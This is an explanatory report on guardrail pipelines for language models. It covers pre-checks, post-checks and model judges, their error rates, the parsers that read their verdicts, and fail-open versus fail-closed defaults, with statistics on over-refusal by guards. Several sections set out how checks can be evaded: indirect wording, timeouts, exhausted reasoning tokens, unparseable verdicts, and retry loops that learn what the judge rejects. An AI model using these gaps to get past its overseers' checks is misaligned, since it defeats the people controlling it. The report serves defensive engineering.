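# Guardrail pipelines for language models: checks before and after generation, and models that grade their own output

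## What a guardrail pipeline is

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A guardrail pipeline is a series of checks on the text that passes between a user and the model. Many chatbots, search tools and coding assistants built on these models use one. In a common version, one model call screens the request, another writes the answer, and a third judges the answer before the user sees it.

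Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant, "My parcel was due on Tuesday. Where is it?" The shop's program sends the message to a pre-check, which is a check on material before the main model acts on it. The pre-check is a separate model call that receives the message and a short instruction, and returns a verdict that a program can read. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a support assistant whose pre-check is told to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework. The call returns a true-or-false value with some reasoning. The parcel question would yield "false", so the program would continue.

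The main model, which writes the answer, then receives the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the program has looked up about the order. It returns a draft saying that the parcel left the depot this morning and should arrive on Thursday. The program holds the draft and sends it to a post-check, which checks the main model's answer before it takes effect. The post-check receives the draft, an instruction describing an unacceptable answer and sometimes the customer's question. It returns a verdict or a score. In this case it finds nothing wrong, so the program releases the draft. The customer sees one reply, though producing it took three calls.

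A check's verdict has no effect until ordinary code acts on it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Amazon's hosted service responds to violations. If the input check finds a violation, the service sends the user a prepared message and discards the main model's output. If the response check finds a violation, the service replaces the response with a prepared message or masks the sensitive part. If neither check finds a violation, the service returns the response unchanged.

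A single model can make all three calls. In an example from OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a small model, gpt-4o-mini, does this for an assistant that may discuss cats and dogs but may not recommend breeds. A user asks which dogs suit people who like cats. The pre-check allows the question because it is on topic. The post-check scores the answer 5 on a five-point scale for breed recommendations, and the program withholds it because it blocks any score of 3 or more. The simplest reason to check both the question and the answer is that an acceptable question can lead to an unacceptable answer.

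### Why a model that already refuses needs checks

Developers of language models train them to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not cover most of what a shop that uses a model cares about. For example, a general model will solve 2x + 3 = 11, which harms nobody, but the shop does not want to pay for algebra help. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, distinguishes rules that training embeds in a model from rules that a developer adds while the product runs. Embedded rules are hard to change, and each new one takes a large set of responses that people have rated. Rules added at runtime work with different models, and a person can read them. A company that rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it at all.

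The shop could write "discuss only orders and returns" into the main model's instructions. Rebedea and colleagues note that this kind of prompting is the most common way to add a custom rule. But the same model call then processes both the rule and any attempt by the user to argue around it. A separate check evaluates the request again, without also having to produce an answer for the customer.

Personal data is a different problem, because the same answer can be harmless in one setting and a leak in another. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a call centre that uses a model to summarise conversations between customers and staff. Even an accurate summary may well contain the caller's name and email address. A guardrail can mask them with tags such as {NAME} and {EMAIL} before the summary is passed on.

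Some harmful requests get past training. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Harmful requests often succeed without any such trick. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent fixed, and sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model. The model answered 12 of the requests at least once when the wording was blunt, and 340 when it was indirect. To test whether softer wording simply drew milder answers, Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt and answered when softer, 297 drew at least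 one answer that both graders rated harmful.

Rebedea and colleagues found some direct evidence that checks close part of this gap. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. Without checks, the system blocked about 93% of the harmful prompts. With a pre-check and a post-check, it blocked close to 99%, but it also blocked 2% of the helpful ones. The test was easy because it used the harmful prompts with the highest harm scores in their source collection. Karne's results suggest that the system would have blocked fewer harmful prompts if their wording had been subtler. The model is also several generations old.

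Developers of the leading models now combine training with checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to behave well as the main way to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitoring as an additional layer. Anthropic runs automated checks on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attacks on four leading models. The combined safeguards held for two of the models but were broken for under $300 in the other two.

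### Guardrails, safety training and evaluations

A guardrail is a check that runs on live traffic, outside the model's training, and can block, change or flag a request, an answer or an action. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. This definition covers both detection and enforcement, and a system can fail at either. For example, a check may detect a leaked address, but the surrounding code may still send it.

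Safety training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that the same computation that produces answers can also produce refusals. The developer cannot switch off those refusals for one customer or read them as written rules. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can revise it by editing a word list or a paragraph of instructions.

An evaluation measures answers afterwards and blocks nothing. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* describes a guardrail as sitting directly in the path between request and response, while an evaluator's verdicts go to dashboards and regression tests. The same checker can do both jobs. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a "detect" setting next to "block" and "mask". In detect mode, the checker reports what it found and the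 service takes no action, so a developer can measure a check on real traffic before letting it block anything.

Sources disagree somewhat about where a slow, model-based check belongs, though more over cost and reliability than over what a guardrail is. hamel.dev recommends keeping most guardrails fast, simple and deterministic, able to run within a few milliseconds, and using a language model as a live judge only where time and reliability allow. The OpenAI guides put a language model in the live path from the start.

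### The kinds of checker

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, list banned phrases, trained classifiers, a second model acting as judge, and monitors that inspect each action of a model able to run code or use tools. Sorted by what produces the verdict, checkers on text come in four kinds:

- A fixed rule, such as a list of banned phrases or a pattern that matches card numbers, is quick and predictable but misses anything phrased in a way its writer did not foresee.
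- A small classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give text a score for a category such as insults or violence.
- A guard model is a separate language model that its developer has trained to classify text as allowed or not allowed. Meta's Llama Guard is one, and its users can supply their own categories.
- A prompted general model is an ordinary language model with a written policy and a request for a verdict, so changing the policy means rewriting the prompt.

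Some classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes classifiers of this sort that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, so they are not strictly pre-checks or post-checks.

This report covers checks made by model calls, especially calls to a prompted general model, because that kind of checker can be the main model itself. It discusses fixed rules and small classifiers mainly for comparison.

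### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Every checker makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, also called the false negative rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, also called the false positive rate. Many checkers return a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the check flags an item. (With whole-number scores, developers usually name the lowest score that counts.)

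Take an invented check that scores requests from 1 to 5, and give it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Flag at a score of | Harmful, flagged (hits) | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 97 | 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 or more | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| 4 or more | 70 | 30 | 1 | 99 |

With the threshold at 3, the miss rate is 10% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Lowering it to 2 catches seven more harmful requests but also blocks fifteen more harmless ones. Changing the threshold doesn't make the check itself better or worse, so a developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs a better check.

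The 2023 tutorial from OpenAI contains a small example of this. Its last test question, about advice for a new dog owner, should pass both checks. The post-check gave the answer a 3, and the program blocked it. A threshold of 4 would have let it through. The tutorial does not print the answer, so we can't tell whether this was a false alarm or the main model had mentioned a breed or two.

Much less than half of real traffic is harmful, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the check with its threshold at 3 flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. More than 98% of the requests it flags are harmless. Researchers use strict settings for this reason. Karne, for example, set every check to flag just 1% of 10,000 benign prompts.

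At that setting, the miss rate depended heavily on which harmful requests were in the test set. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of Karne's requests in their blunt wording and 15% of the same requests in their indirect wording, so its miss rate was 6% or 85% with the same check and threshold. A miss rate therefore means very little without a description of the test set.

The harm from an error depends on what the program does with a flag. OpenAI advises a very low threshold for flagging jailbreaks, where a miss can do lasting damage to a business, but accepts a few misses from a guardrail about dog breeds. A pipeline can also make false alarms less harmful. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a request that triggers a classifier goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so a student with an innocent question can still get an answer.

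A check can avoid misses by blocking everything or avoid false alarms by passing everything, but it is difficult to avoid both at once. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any string of text, a program can avoid both exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every possible output whether it breaks the policy. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements, or on code that does something harmful when run, is not, at least in the idealised form the proof covers. For an undecidable policy, every check, including one that is itself a language model, errs on infinitely many outputs. The theorem sets no minimum on the average error, so a check can still be accurate enough to be useful on ordinary traffic.

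Each of the three calls in the shop's pipeline can therefore make mistakes, and adding a call does not automatically make the pipeline safer. An added call brings its own false alarms, and, as Karne points out, it gains nothing by catching a request that the main model would have refused anyway. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a check built on a language model has the same vulnerabilities as the model it guards. One well-made attack may therefore get past both.

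## How the three calls are wired together

OpenAI's 2023 tutorial on the cat and dog assistant contains a complete pipeline short enough to follow step by step. The pipeline calls the same model three times, and only the prompt and one setting change between calls.

### OpenAI's cat and dog assistant

The screening prompt names cats and dogs as the permitted topics and tells the model to reply "allowed" or "not_allowed". The program sets this call's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to 0, so the same question should nearly always get the same verdict. The answering call has a temperature of 0.5 and a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. That instruction doesn't mention the permitted topics or the ban on recommending breeds, so only the two checks enforce these rules.

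The program is meant to run the screening call and the answering call at the same time. If the verdict is "not_allowed", it cancels the answer and returns a fixed sentence saying that the assistant only talks about cats and dogs. Otherwise it waits for the answer and puts it into a third prompt, which contains a description of the unwanted content, three grading steps and, at the end, an instruction to return only a score. A score of 1 means no explicit breed advice, and 5 means several named breeds. The program converts the reply to a whole number and, if it is 3 or more, sends a second fixed message instead of the answer.

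OpenAI ran three prompts through the finished program. The post-check blocked the answers to the two about dogs, and the topic check stopped the third, "I want to talk about horses". Only the refusal to the new dog owner was unintended.

An early version of the tutorial, *How to use guardrails* (2023), put the same three questions to gpt-3.5-turbo, and the dog owner got an answer that advised choosing a breed to suit one's lifestyle but named none. OpenAI kept the threshold at 3 when it changed the model, and a harmless question went from passing to failing. The newer model may have written a different answer, though, and two runs can't show which model is the better judge. A developer who changes models should probably set the threshold again, and OpenAI recommends choosing it with a set of test examples.

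### NVIDIA's yes-or-no self-check

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit normally makes the three calls one after another. *LLM Self-Check* documents the current version, in which a developer lists the checks in a configuration file and writes a prompt for each. If a prompt is missing, the toolkit raises an error when it loads the configuration, before any customer uses the system.

The short input prompt contains the user's message and the question of whether it would lead a language model to break moderation policies or give an answer it should not give. The model replies yes or no, and "yes" means block. A function converts the reply to true (allowed) or false (blocked), and a few lines of configuration act on the result. If it is false, the toolkit sends "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." and stops before the main model runs. If it is true, the main model writes its answer, and the output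 check puts that answer into a second prompt with the question of whether it is illegal, unethical or harmful to any person. A "yes" again leads to the refusal.

These short prompts leave the model to work out what counts as harmful. NVIDIA also supplies longer prompts that it describes as more robust but slower. The long input prompt lists ten grounds for blocking, including abusive language, requests to impersonate someone, garbled text and any code. Because it blocks code, a shop that sells programming books couldn't use the list unchanged. NVIDIA presents all its prompts as starting points and suggests a guard model for developers whose main model doesn't follow them reliably.

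The toolkit can also run the checks without generating an answer, so a developer can test a configuration. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* shows a sample in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, checks a question about how to collect a life insurance policy and the reply "You are stupid." The input check blocks the question, although it breaks none of the ten rules in the sample's input policy. The output check passes the insult, which arguably complies with the output policy because that policy forbids explicit and harmful content but requires politeness only in refusals. One sample can't establish an error rate, but OpenAI's and NVIDIA's own demonstrations each contain what looks like a false alarm.

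### Before the answer or alongside it

Each chained call adds time and cost. Rebedea and colleagues reported in 2023 that another NeMo feature, which steers a conversation by making three dependent calls for each reply, took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call. A pre-check usually takes less time than that because its reply is a word or a number. NVIDIA now advertises about half a second of added delay for its guardrails.

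Suppose that the shop's pre-check takes half a second, the answer takes three seconds and the post-check takes another half second. The program can run the pre-check first or start it together with the main model:

| When the pre-check runs | A permitted answer arrives after | Main-model work on a blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main model | 4 seconds | None |
| Alongside the main model | 3.5 seconds | Half a second of writing |

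In the first arrangement, the total time is the sum of the three calls. In the second, the program waits for the slower of the pre-check and the answer, then for the post-check. This saves the shorter of the pre-check and answer times. The main model also spends at most that long writing an answer to a blocked request, provided that cancelling a call really stops it. Running a quick pre-check alongside the main model therefore saves little time and wastes little of the model's work. If the pre-check took four seconds and the answer three, running them together would save three seconds on every permitted request, but the main model would finish a whole answer to every blocked one.

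Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, which documents a Python library, gives the same formulas for these two arrangements and adds a third, in which the check runs in the background after the response. The check adds no delay but can't stop the answer, so it works as an evaluator rather than a guardrail.

NeMo has an experimental option for running the pre-check alongside the main model. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* sets out how the toolkit settles the race:

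- If the pre-check finishes first and flags the request, the toolkit cancels the main call and sends the refusal.
- If the pre-check finishes first and passes the request, the toolkit waits for the answer.
- If the answer finishes first, the toolkit holds it until the verdict arrives, and discards it if the verdict is unsafe.

Any answer that is not discarded then goes to the post-check as usual. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe. The other 98% get faster answers, but the developer pays for some tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that no user will see.

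That example leaves out false alarms. The program discards the answer to every flagged request, even if the request was harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the invented check with its threshold at 3 flags 5,085 requests out of 100,000. The shop would then pay for discarded answers on about 5% of its traffic, nearly all of them to harmless questions. To estimate this cost, a developer needs to know the share of requests that the check flags, which can be many times the share that is unsafe.

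OpenAI's tutorial recommends the parallel arrangement, but its printed log shows the topic verdict coming back before the answering call starts. Each call sits inside a function that Python can pause, but the call itself runs without a point where Python can pause it, so the first must finish before the second begins. In the log, the answer to the horse question arrives before the program acts on the verdict, so there is no call left to cancel, and both calls add to the user's wait and the developer's bill.

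The early version of the code also had a race condition. If the two calls had actually run at the same time and the answer had arrived first, the program would have continued without the topic verdict. The current code waits for the verdict before continuing.

Running an input check alongside the main model can waste tokens, but the greater risk is that the model will take an irreversible action before the check finishes. OpenAI's toolkit for agents, which are models that can use tools as well as write text, runs input checks this way by default. If the shop's assistant could cancel orders, it might cancel one before the pre-check flagged the request. OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the main model would be too expensive or risky.

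### The stages of OpenAI's Guardrails library

A check that changes the request has to finish before the main model starts. Suppose the customer writes, "My parcel was due on Tuesday, and my email is ana@example.com." If the shop wants to keep the email address from the main model, it has to mask it before the model receives the message. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that input checks that alter text can produce wrong results when run in parallel, because the outcome depends on which operation finishes first.

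OpenAI's current Guardrails library, a package that developers can put in place of the ordinary OpenAI client, separates the two kinds of pre-check. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes three stages, each of them optional:

1. Pre-flight checks run before the main model. Masking personal data belongs here.
2. Input checks run alongside the main model. OpenAI's example is jailbreak detection, which needs only to read the request.
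3. Output checks run on what the model has written, for instance to check facts or compliance with a policy.

The pre-flight stage would mask the address in the customer's message. The main model would then begin its answer while the jailbreak check read the message. The output checks would start once there was an answer to examine.

Many products show an answer word by word as the model writes it, which weakens the third stage. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that the library waits for every check by default. If a developer turns on streaming, the output checks run while the user is already reading, and forbidden text may appear briefly before a check flags it. OpenAI recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters. NVIDIA describes a middle course in NeMo's streaming mode, which splits the answer into chunks and checks each one.

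### Turning a reply into a decision

A prompted model returns text, and code called a parser turns that text into "block" or "pass". The parser can let a harmful request through even when the model has judged it correctly.

The tutorial's topic check blocks a request only if the model's reply is exactly "not_allowed". If the reply has a capital letter, a full stop or a sentence of explanation, the program treats the request as allowed. It does the same if the reply is empty or is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which a model trained to refuse might well write when it reads a harmful request. OpenAI's own description of the design is stricter than its code, because it says the program returns an answer only if the check replies "allowed". If the code tested for exactly that word instead, it would block the request in all of these cases.

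The breed score has the opposite weakness. Python can convert "3" into a number but raises an error on "Score: 3". The tutorial's code doesn't catch the error, so the program stops and the user gets no answer.

NeMo's original output check had a different problem. Under its 2023 prompt, the model had to say whether the answer was legal, ethical and not harmful, so "no" was the bad verdict. The code that Rebedea and colleagues published blocked the answer if the letters "no" appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even inside words such as "nothing", "know" and "not". The reply "Yes, this output is legal, ethical and not harmful" would therefore have blocked a harmless answer. An empty reply would have let the answer through, because it doesn't contain those letters.

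NVIDIA has since reversed the question in the output check, so "yes" now means block, as it does in the input check, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.self_check.output_check.actions*. The parser still searches for keywords. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, "unsafe" or "yes" marks the content as unsafe, and "safe" or "no" marks it as safe. Since "unsafe" contains "safe", such a parser has to compare whole words or look for "unsafe" first. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* gives a prompt for the guard model ShieldGemma that requests a yes or no followed by step-by-step reasoning, so a reply could contain keywords for both verdicts, as in "Yes, because this request is not safe".

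The four parsers handle awkward replies in different ways:

| Check | Blocks when | Correct verdict with extra words | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, topic | The reply is exactly "not_allowed" | Passes | Passes |
| OpenAI, breed score | The number is 3 or more | Error, no answer | Error, no answer |
| Rebedea and colleagues, output (2023) | "no" occurs anywhere | Depends on the words | Passes |
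| NVIDIA, self-check (current) | "yes" or "unsafe" occurs | Depends on the keywords | Blocks |

Empty replies have become more common with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their verdict. The steps and the verdict share one token allowance. NeMo's default allowance is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA's example raises it to 2,048. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no visible text, so the toolkit logs a warning and blocks the item. A developer who switches to a reasoning model without raising the limit may therefore see harmless requests refused, especially those that need longer reasoning. The 2023 output parser would have let these items through unchecked.

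How a keyword parser should read "yes" also depends on the question. In NeMo's fact-checking prompt, "yes" is the good verdict because it means the evidence supports the answer, so the code has to reverse the usual reading. NVIDIA warns developers who write their own prompts to adjust the logic in the same way. Scores can also run in either direction. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a score from 0 to 100 on which high is good, and the software blocks anything below a threshold of 70 to 75 by default. A developer who kept the tutorial's rule of blocking high scores would block good requests and let bad ones through.

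Cloudera's score for a request combines resistance to prompt injection (instructions meant to override the developer's own), weighted 40, resistance to jailbreaks, weighted 35, and relevance, weighted 25. If the total is a simple weighted average, a request with full marks for the first two and none for relevance scores 75. That meets even the higher default threshold, so an entirely off-topic request could pass. Separate thresholds for each criterion would avoid this.

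Requiring the checker to reply with named fields works better than searching its reply for words. In OpenAI's maths homework example, the checker fills in a true-or-false field, which the program then reads. This removes the ambiguity of ordinary language, but the reply still has to have the right form. A user of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, reported in *CrewAI Guardrails output issue* that a checker had returned "valid: true" followed by extra text. The program couldn't read the reply because of the extra text, so it raised an error instead of accepting the answer.

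### What can follow a flag

A flag usually leads to a refusal. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a flag raises an exception, which interrupts the program. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that suppresses the exception and returns the verdicts with the response, so that the developer can choose what to do. With that setting, the check blocks nothing unless the developer's code acts on the verdicts.

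A fixed refusal needs no further model call and can't break the policy, but it can confuse a customer who writes in another language. NeMo can detect the language of the request and send the refusal in that language if it is one of nine supported, or in English otherwise. OpenAI advises adding a message to the conversation history only after it passes the checks. Otherwise the program sends the blocked message to the main model again on every later turn.

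Redaction keeps the useful part of an answer, as when AWS's service masks a caller's name in a summary. It requires a check that can locate the offending words, rather than one that only passes or fails the whole answer.

A warning suits a check that relies on weak evidence. Rebedea and colleagues describe a check for invented facts that samples several answers to the same question and has a model judge whether they agree. If they don't, the toolkit leaves the answer in place and adds a note that it may be wrong. For questions about an employment report, the program has a text to compare with the answer. The toolkit then removes an unsupported answer and tells the user that it doesn't know.

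The program can also have the main model try again. Conductor's *LLM with Guardrails*, an example for an open-source workflow engine, allows one retry. The post-check returns a verdict and a specific instruction for repairing the draft. Another call tells the model to make only that repair, and a second check judges the result. If the new draft also fails, the workflow refuses the request. A request that needs the repair takes five model calls instead of three. Conductor limits the loop because repeated attempts use up tokens and may produce an answer that only evades the judge. Each failed attempt gives the rewriting model more information about what the judge rejects, so a draft that passes after a retry is weaker evidence of compliance than one that passes the first time.

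Conductor's finished workflow returns the original answer and the repaired answer in separate fields. An application that reads the wrong field will show the user the draft that the check rejected.

Finally, the program can pass the decision to a person. In OpenAI's example, a customer wants to cancel order 123, the model proposes the cancellation, and the program pauses before carrying it out. The program can save its state, wait until someone approves or rejects the action, and then resume the same run. Few customers would wait an hour for someone to approve a routine reply, so this response is better suited to actions with lasting effects. With agents, the program can also return the blocked action to the model so that the model can continue in some other way.

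### When a check does not run

If a checker times out, loses its connection or reaches a usage limit, the program has no verdict. It can then fail open, letting the item through, or fail closed, blocking it.

The products have different documented defaults for when a call fails. If the content filter in Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The service reports success and puts an error message among the filter results, so a program that reads only the answer can't detect that the filter never ran. OpenAI's Guardrails library also fails open by default, in a mode it calls "fail-safe", although engineers normally use that term for a system that stops in a safe condition. A stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an exception instead. NeMo fails closed by default when a model call goes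 wrong. It catches the error and returns "Internal server error", according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.exceptions*.

One pipeline can stop when a check malfunctions in one way and carry on when it malfunctions in another, without its developer having chosen either behavior. The cat and dog program stops if the topic check's call raises an error, but carries on if the call succeeds and returns nonsense. In Conductor's example, the workflow writes an answer only if the input verdict is true, so a verdict that is neither true nor false produces no answer. After the output check, the workflow acts only on a verdict of false, so a verdict that is neither true nor false releases the draft.

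The argument for failing open is that it keeps the system available. If the invented check from earlier, which catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones, fails at random on 1% of 100,000 requests, about one of those 1,000 requests is harmful. Failing open lets through roughly one more harmful request than a working check would, while failing closed turns away about 950 harmless requests that would otherwise have passed. Few developers would block that many harmless requests to enforce a rule about dog breeds, and the main model's own training still gives some protection against worse requests.

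That calculation depends on the failures being random, but an attacker can try to cause them. A very long message may make a checker time out. A puzzling one may use up a reasoning model's tokens, or produce a reply that the parser can't read. Each of these is a way past the check if the pipeline fails open, whereas failing closed gives the attacker only a refusal. Developers therefore have more reason to fail closed on unreadable and unfinished verdicts, which the content of a request can cause, than on a general outage, which it usually can't. An outage also matters less where one model makes all three calls, because the main model will probably be down too, leaving no answer to release.

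The possible damage also matters. For authorised cybersecurity work, in which a model may act on live systems, OpenAI advises failing closed if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. A wrong command may delete data, which is worse than a delay.

Some failures are permanent. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of an error that its library ignores by default. If the name were misspelt in the configuration, the check would fail on every request and the pipeline would pass all of them, while the product appeared to work normally. Conductor recommends recording passes as well as blocks, because nobody can tell from a log of blocks alone that a check has stopped rejecting anything. A developer can also regularly send a request that the check should block, and raise an alarm if an ordinary answer comes back.

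## What each check can see: the request, the answer, or both

A check can use only the text that the program gives it. A pre-check reads the request before the model answers, so it has to predict whether answering would lead to harm. An answer-only post-check has to judge whether the answer is harmful on its own, without the request. An exchange check is a post-check that reads both the request and the answer, so it can judge whether the answer is harmful as a reply to that request.

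All of these checks handle the parcel question easily, but some conversations are harder. Suppose someone asks a general assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous. A worried parent and a person planning self-harm might use the same words. The main model gives the limit on the packet and advises anyone who has taken more to call a poison helpline at once.

A user makes a hateful remark about a group of people, asks what the assistant thinks, and gets the reply "I agree." *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, uses the same words to show why moderators need context, since "I agree" can endorse an exclusionary remark or support someone who objects to it.

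An even harder example comes from *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of test conversations about images. Two users share a photograph of a cliff. One starts by asking about safety precautions, and the other by asking which part of the cliff is best for pushing someone off. Both eventually ask which rocks might give way under weight.

| Conversation | Pre-check | Answer-only post-check | Exchange check |
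|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | May block a question that the model would answer safely | Can pass the safe answer | Can pass the safe answer |
| "I agree." | Can flag the remark, but can't determine how the model will reply | Finds nothing harmful in the words | Can detect the endorsement |
| Loose rocks | Needs the user's first message | Can't distinguish the two users | Needs the user's first message |

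### Judging a request before an answer exists

Pre-checks are hard to build because harmful and legitimate requests often use the same words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that reads only requests. To keep it from relying on alarming words, its developers trained it on pairs of requests with the same topic and vocabulary but different intent. Across seven sets of test requests, the smaller version averaged a 9.5% miss rate and a 4.3% false alarm rate. These rates measure agreement with the benchmark makers' labels for the requests, not how often a main model would have given a harmful answer.

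Benchmarks differ in how they label borderline requests. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of guard models, suggests that some benchmark makers label such a request safe because they expect the model to answer it safely, while others label it unsafe so that it is blocked before it reaches the model.

Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the developer chooses how to treat controversial texts. On a set of requests called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 91 out of 100 when controversial counted as unsafe and 76 when it counted as safe. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On another set of requests, ToxicChat, counting controversial as safe worked better, scoring 83 rather than 69. On seven English sets of answers, the choice never changed the model's score by more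 than about six points. People seem to agree more about which answers are harmful than about which requests are.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that pre-checks refuse too much because they judge a request before an answer exists. A model with safety training often responds to a risky request with a refusal or a warning, but a pre-check blocks the request before the model can respond. Li and Zhan tested the idea on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5, two models that accept images as well as text. Their check, OutGuard, consists of small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity as it produces an answer. The classifiers learned from five language models' votes on whether each answer was harmful, so a harmful request followed by a refusal counted as safe.

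They compared OutGuard with several existing detectors, including one called LoD that also reads internal activity. They ran LoD as published, and again after retraining it on OutGuard's data and labels:

| Check | Safe answers blocked, LLaVA | Harmful answers missed, LLaVA | Safe answers blocked, Qwen | Harmful answers missed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD, as published | 63% | 0.3% | 64% | 0% |
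| LoD, retrained | 11% | 9.5% | 13% | 0.3% |
| OutGuard | 7% | 5.5% | 6% | 1.2% |

Most of the improvement came with the retraining, so OutGuard's design matters less than the labels and data behind it. The labels probably account for part of that improvement and the data for the rest, because the test items came from the same sources as the training items. On items from other sources, the retrained LoD still blocked 28% of safe answers with LLaVA, against 82% for the published version. The gap was narrower with Qwen (44% against 65%).

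The figures also overstate the harm to users. If a check blocks a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway, Li and Zhan count it as an over-refusal, although the user gets a refusal either way. They avoided this problem in a second test with XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The over-refusal rate with OutGuard was 58% for LLaVA and 63% for Qwen. That was lower than with any other check they tried, but still too high for a customer support assistant, which would turn away most harmless questions that sound dangerous. Checking late in the pipeline did not by itself prevent over-refusal. ProGuard, a detector that examines the finished output, blocked about two-thirds of the safe answers in the main test.

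A simpler experiment is to give one guard model the request alone, and then the request with the full answer. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, did this with two small guard models protecting GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They measured how often harmless but sensitive requests ended in a refusal, and how often jailbreaks succeeded, with GPT-5 as the judge of both:

| Guard model | Main model | Harmless requests refused: request only → both | Jailbreaks that succeeded: request only → both |
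|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o | 26% → 17% | 56% → 30% |
| Qwen3Guard | DeepSeek-R1 | 22% → 16% | 61% → 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | GPT-4o | 17% → 11% | 25% → 22% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | 11% → 13% | 23% → 12% |

Both kinds of error fell in three of the four pairings. Changing the threshold would have reduced one kind and increased the other, so the answer gave the guard model information it couldn't get from the request. The exception is YuFeng-XGuard with DeepSeek-R1, where refusals rose slightly. The averages also obscure the result for one jailbreak, which disguises both the request and the answer. Against it, Qwen3Guard did no better with GPT-4o's answer (73% of attempts succeeded) than without it (69%).

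A pre-check can still stop a request before the main model uses any compute on it and before an agent acts, and these error rates don't measure those benefits. But the results are a reason not to rely on a pre-check alone to judge sensitive questions.

### What the request adds to the answer

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an exchange check in *BeaverTails* because moderation systems that scored the question and the answer separately rejected many questions that a good answer could have made safe. Their check, which they called "QA moderation", judges the pair as a whole. To train it, they had people label more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. Two people labelling the same pair agreed on whether it was safe about 82% of the time. Any check trained on such labels has that disagreement in its training data, even if it reads the whole conversation.

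The request can clarify an ambiguous answer. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades answers by severity, gives the example of a response about consuming "coke", which could mean the drink or the drug. Its guidelines allow a higher grade for an answer that is harmful in every context than for one that is harmful only in some. A check that reads only the answer has to rely on that kind of compromise, but one that also reads the request can usually resolve the ambiguity.

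The request can also mislead a check. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model declines, the check should pass the exchange because the answer is harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built conversations that matched harmful ones up to the first harmful step, where the model refused. Most of the models they used as checkers still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, despite instructions to judge the model's action, not the request, and thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations.

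The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) separately classifies each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and a refusal overrides any finding that the answer is unsafe. This rule depends on recognising refusals accurately. Qwen3Guard also reports refusals, and in one test about 17% of the answers that its middle-sized model labelled refusals were not refusals. Applying GLiGuard's rule to those verdicts would let all the mislabelled answers through, including any harmful ones.

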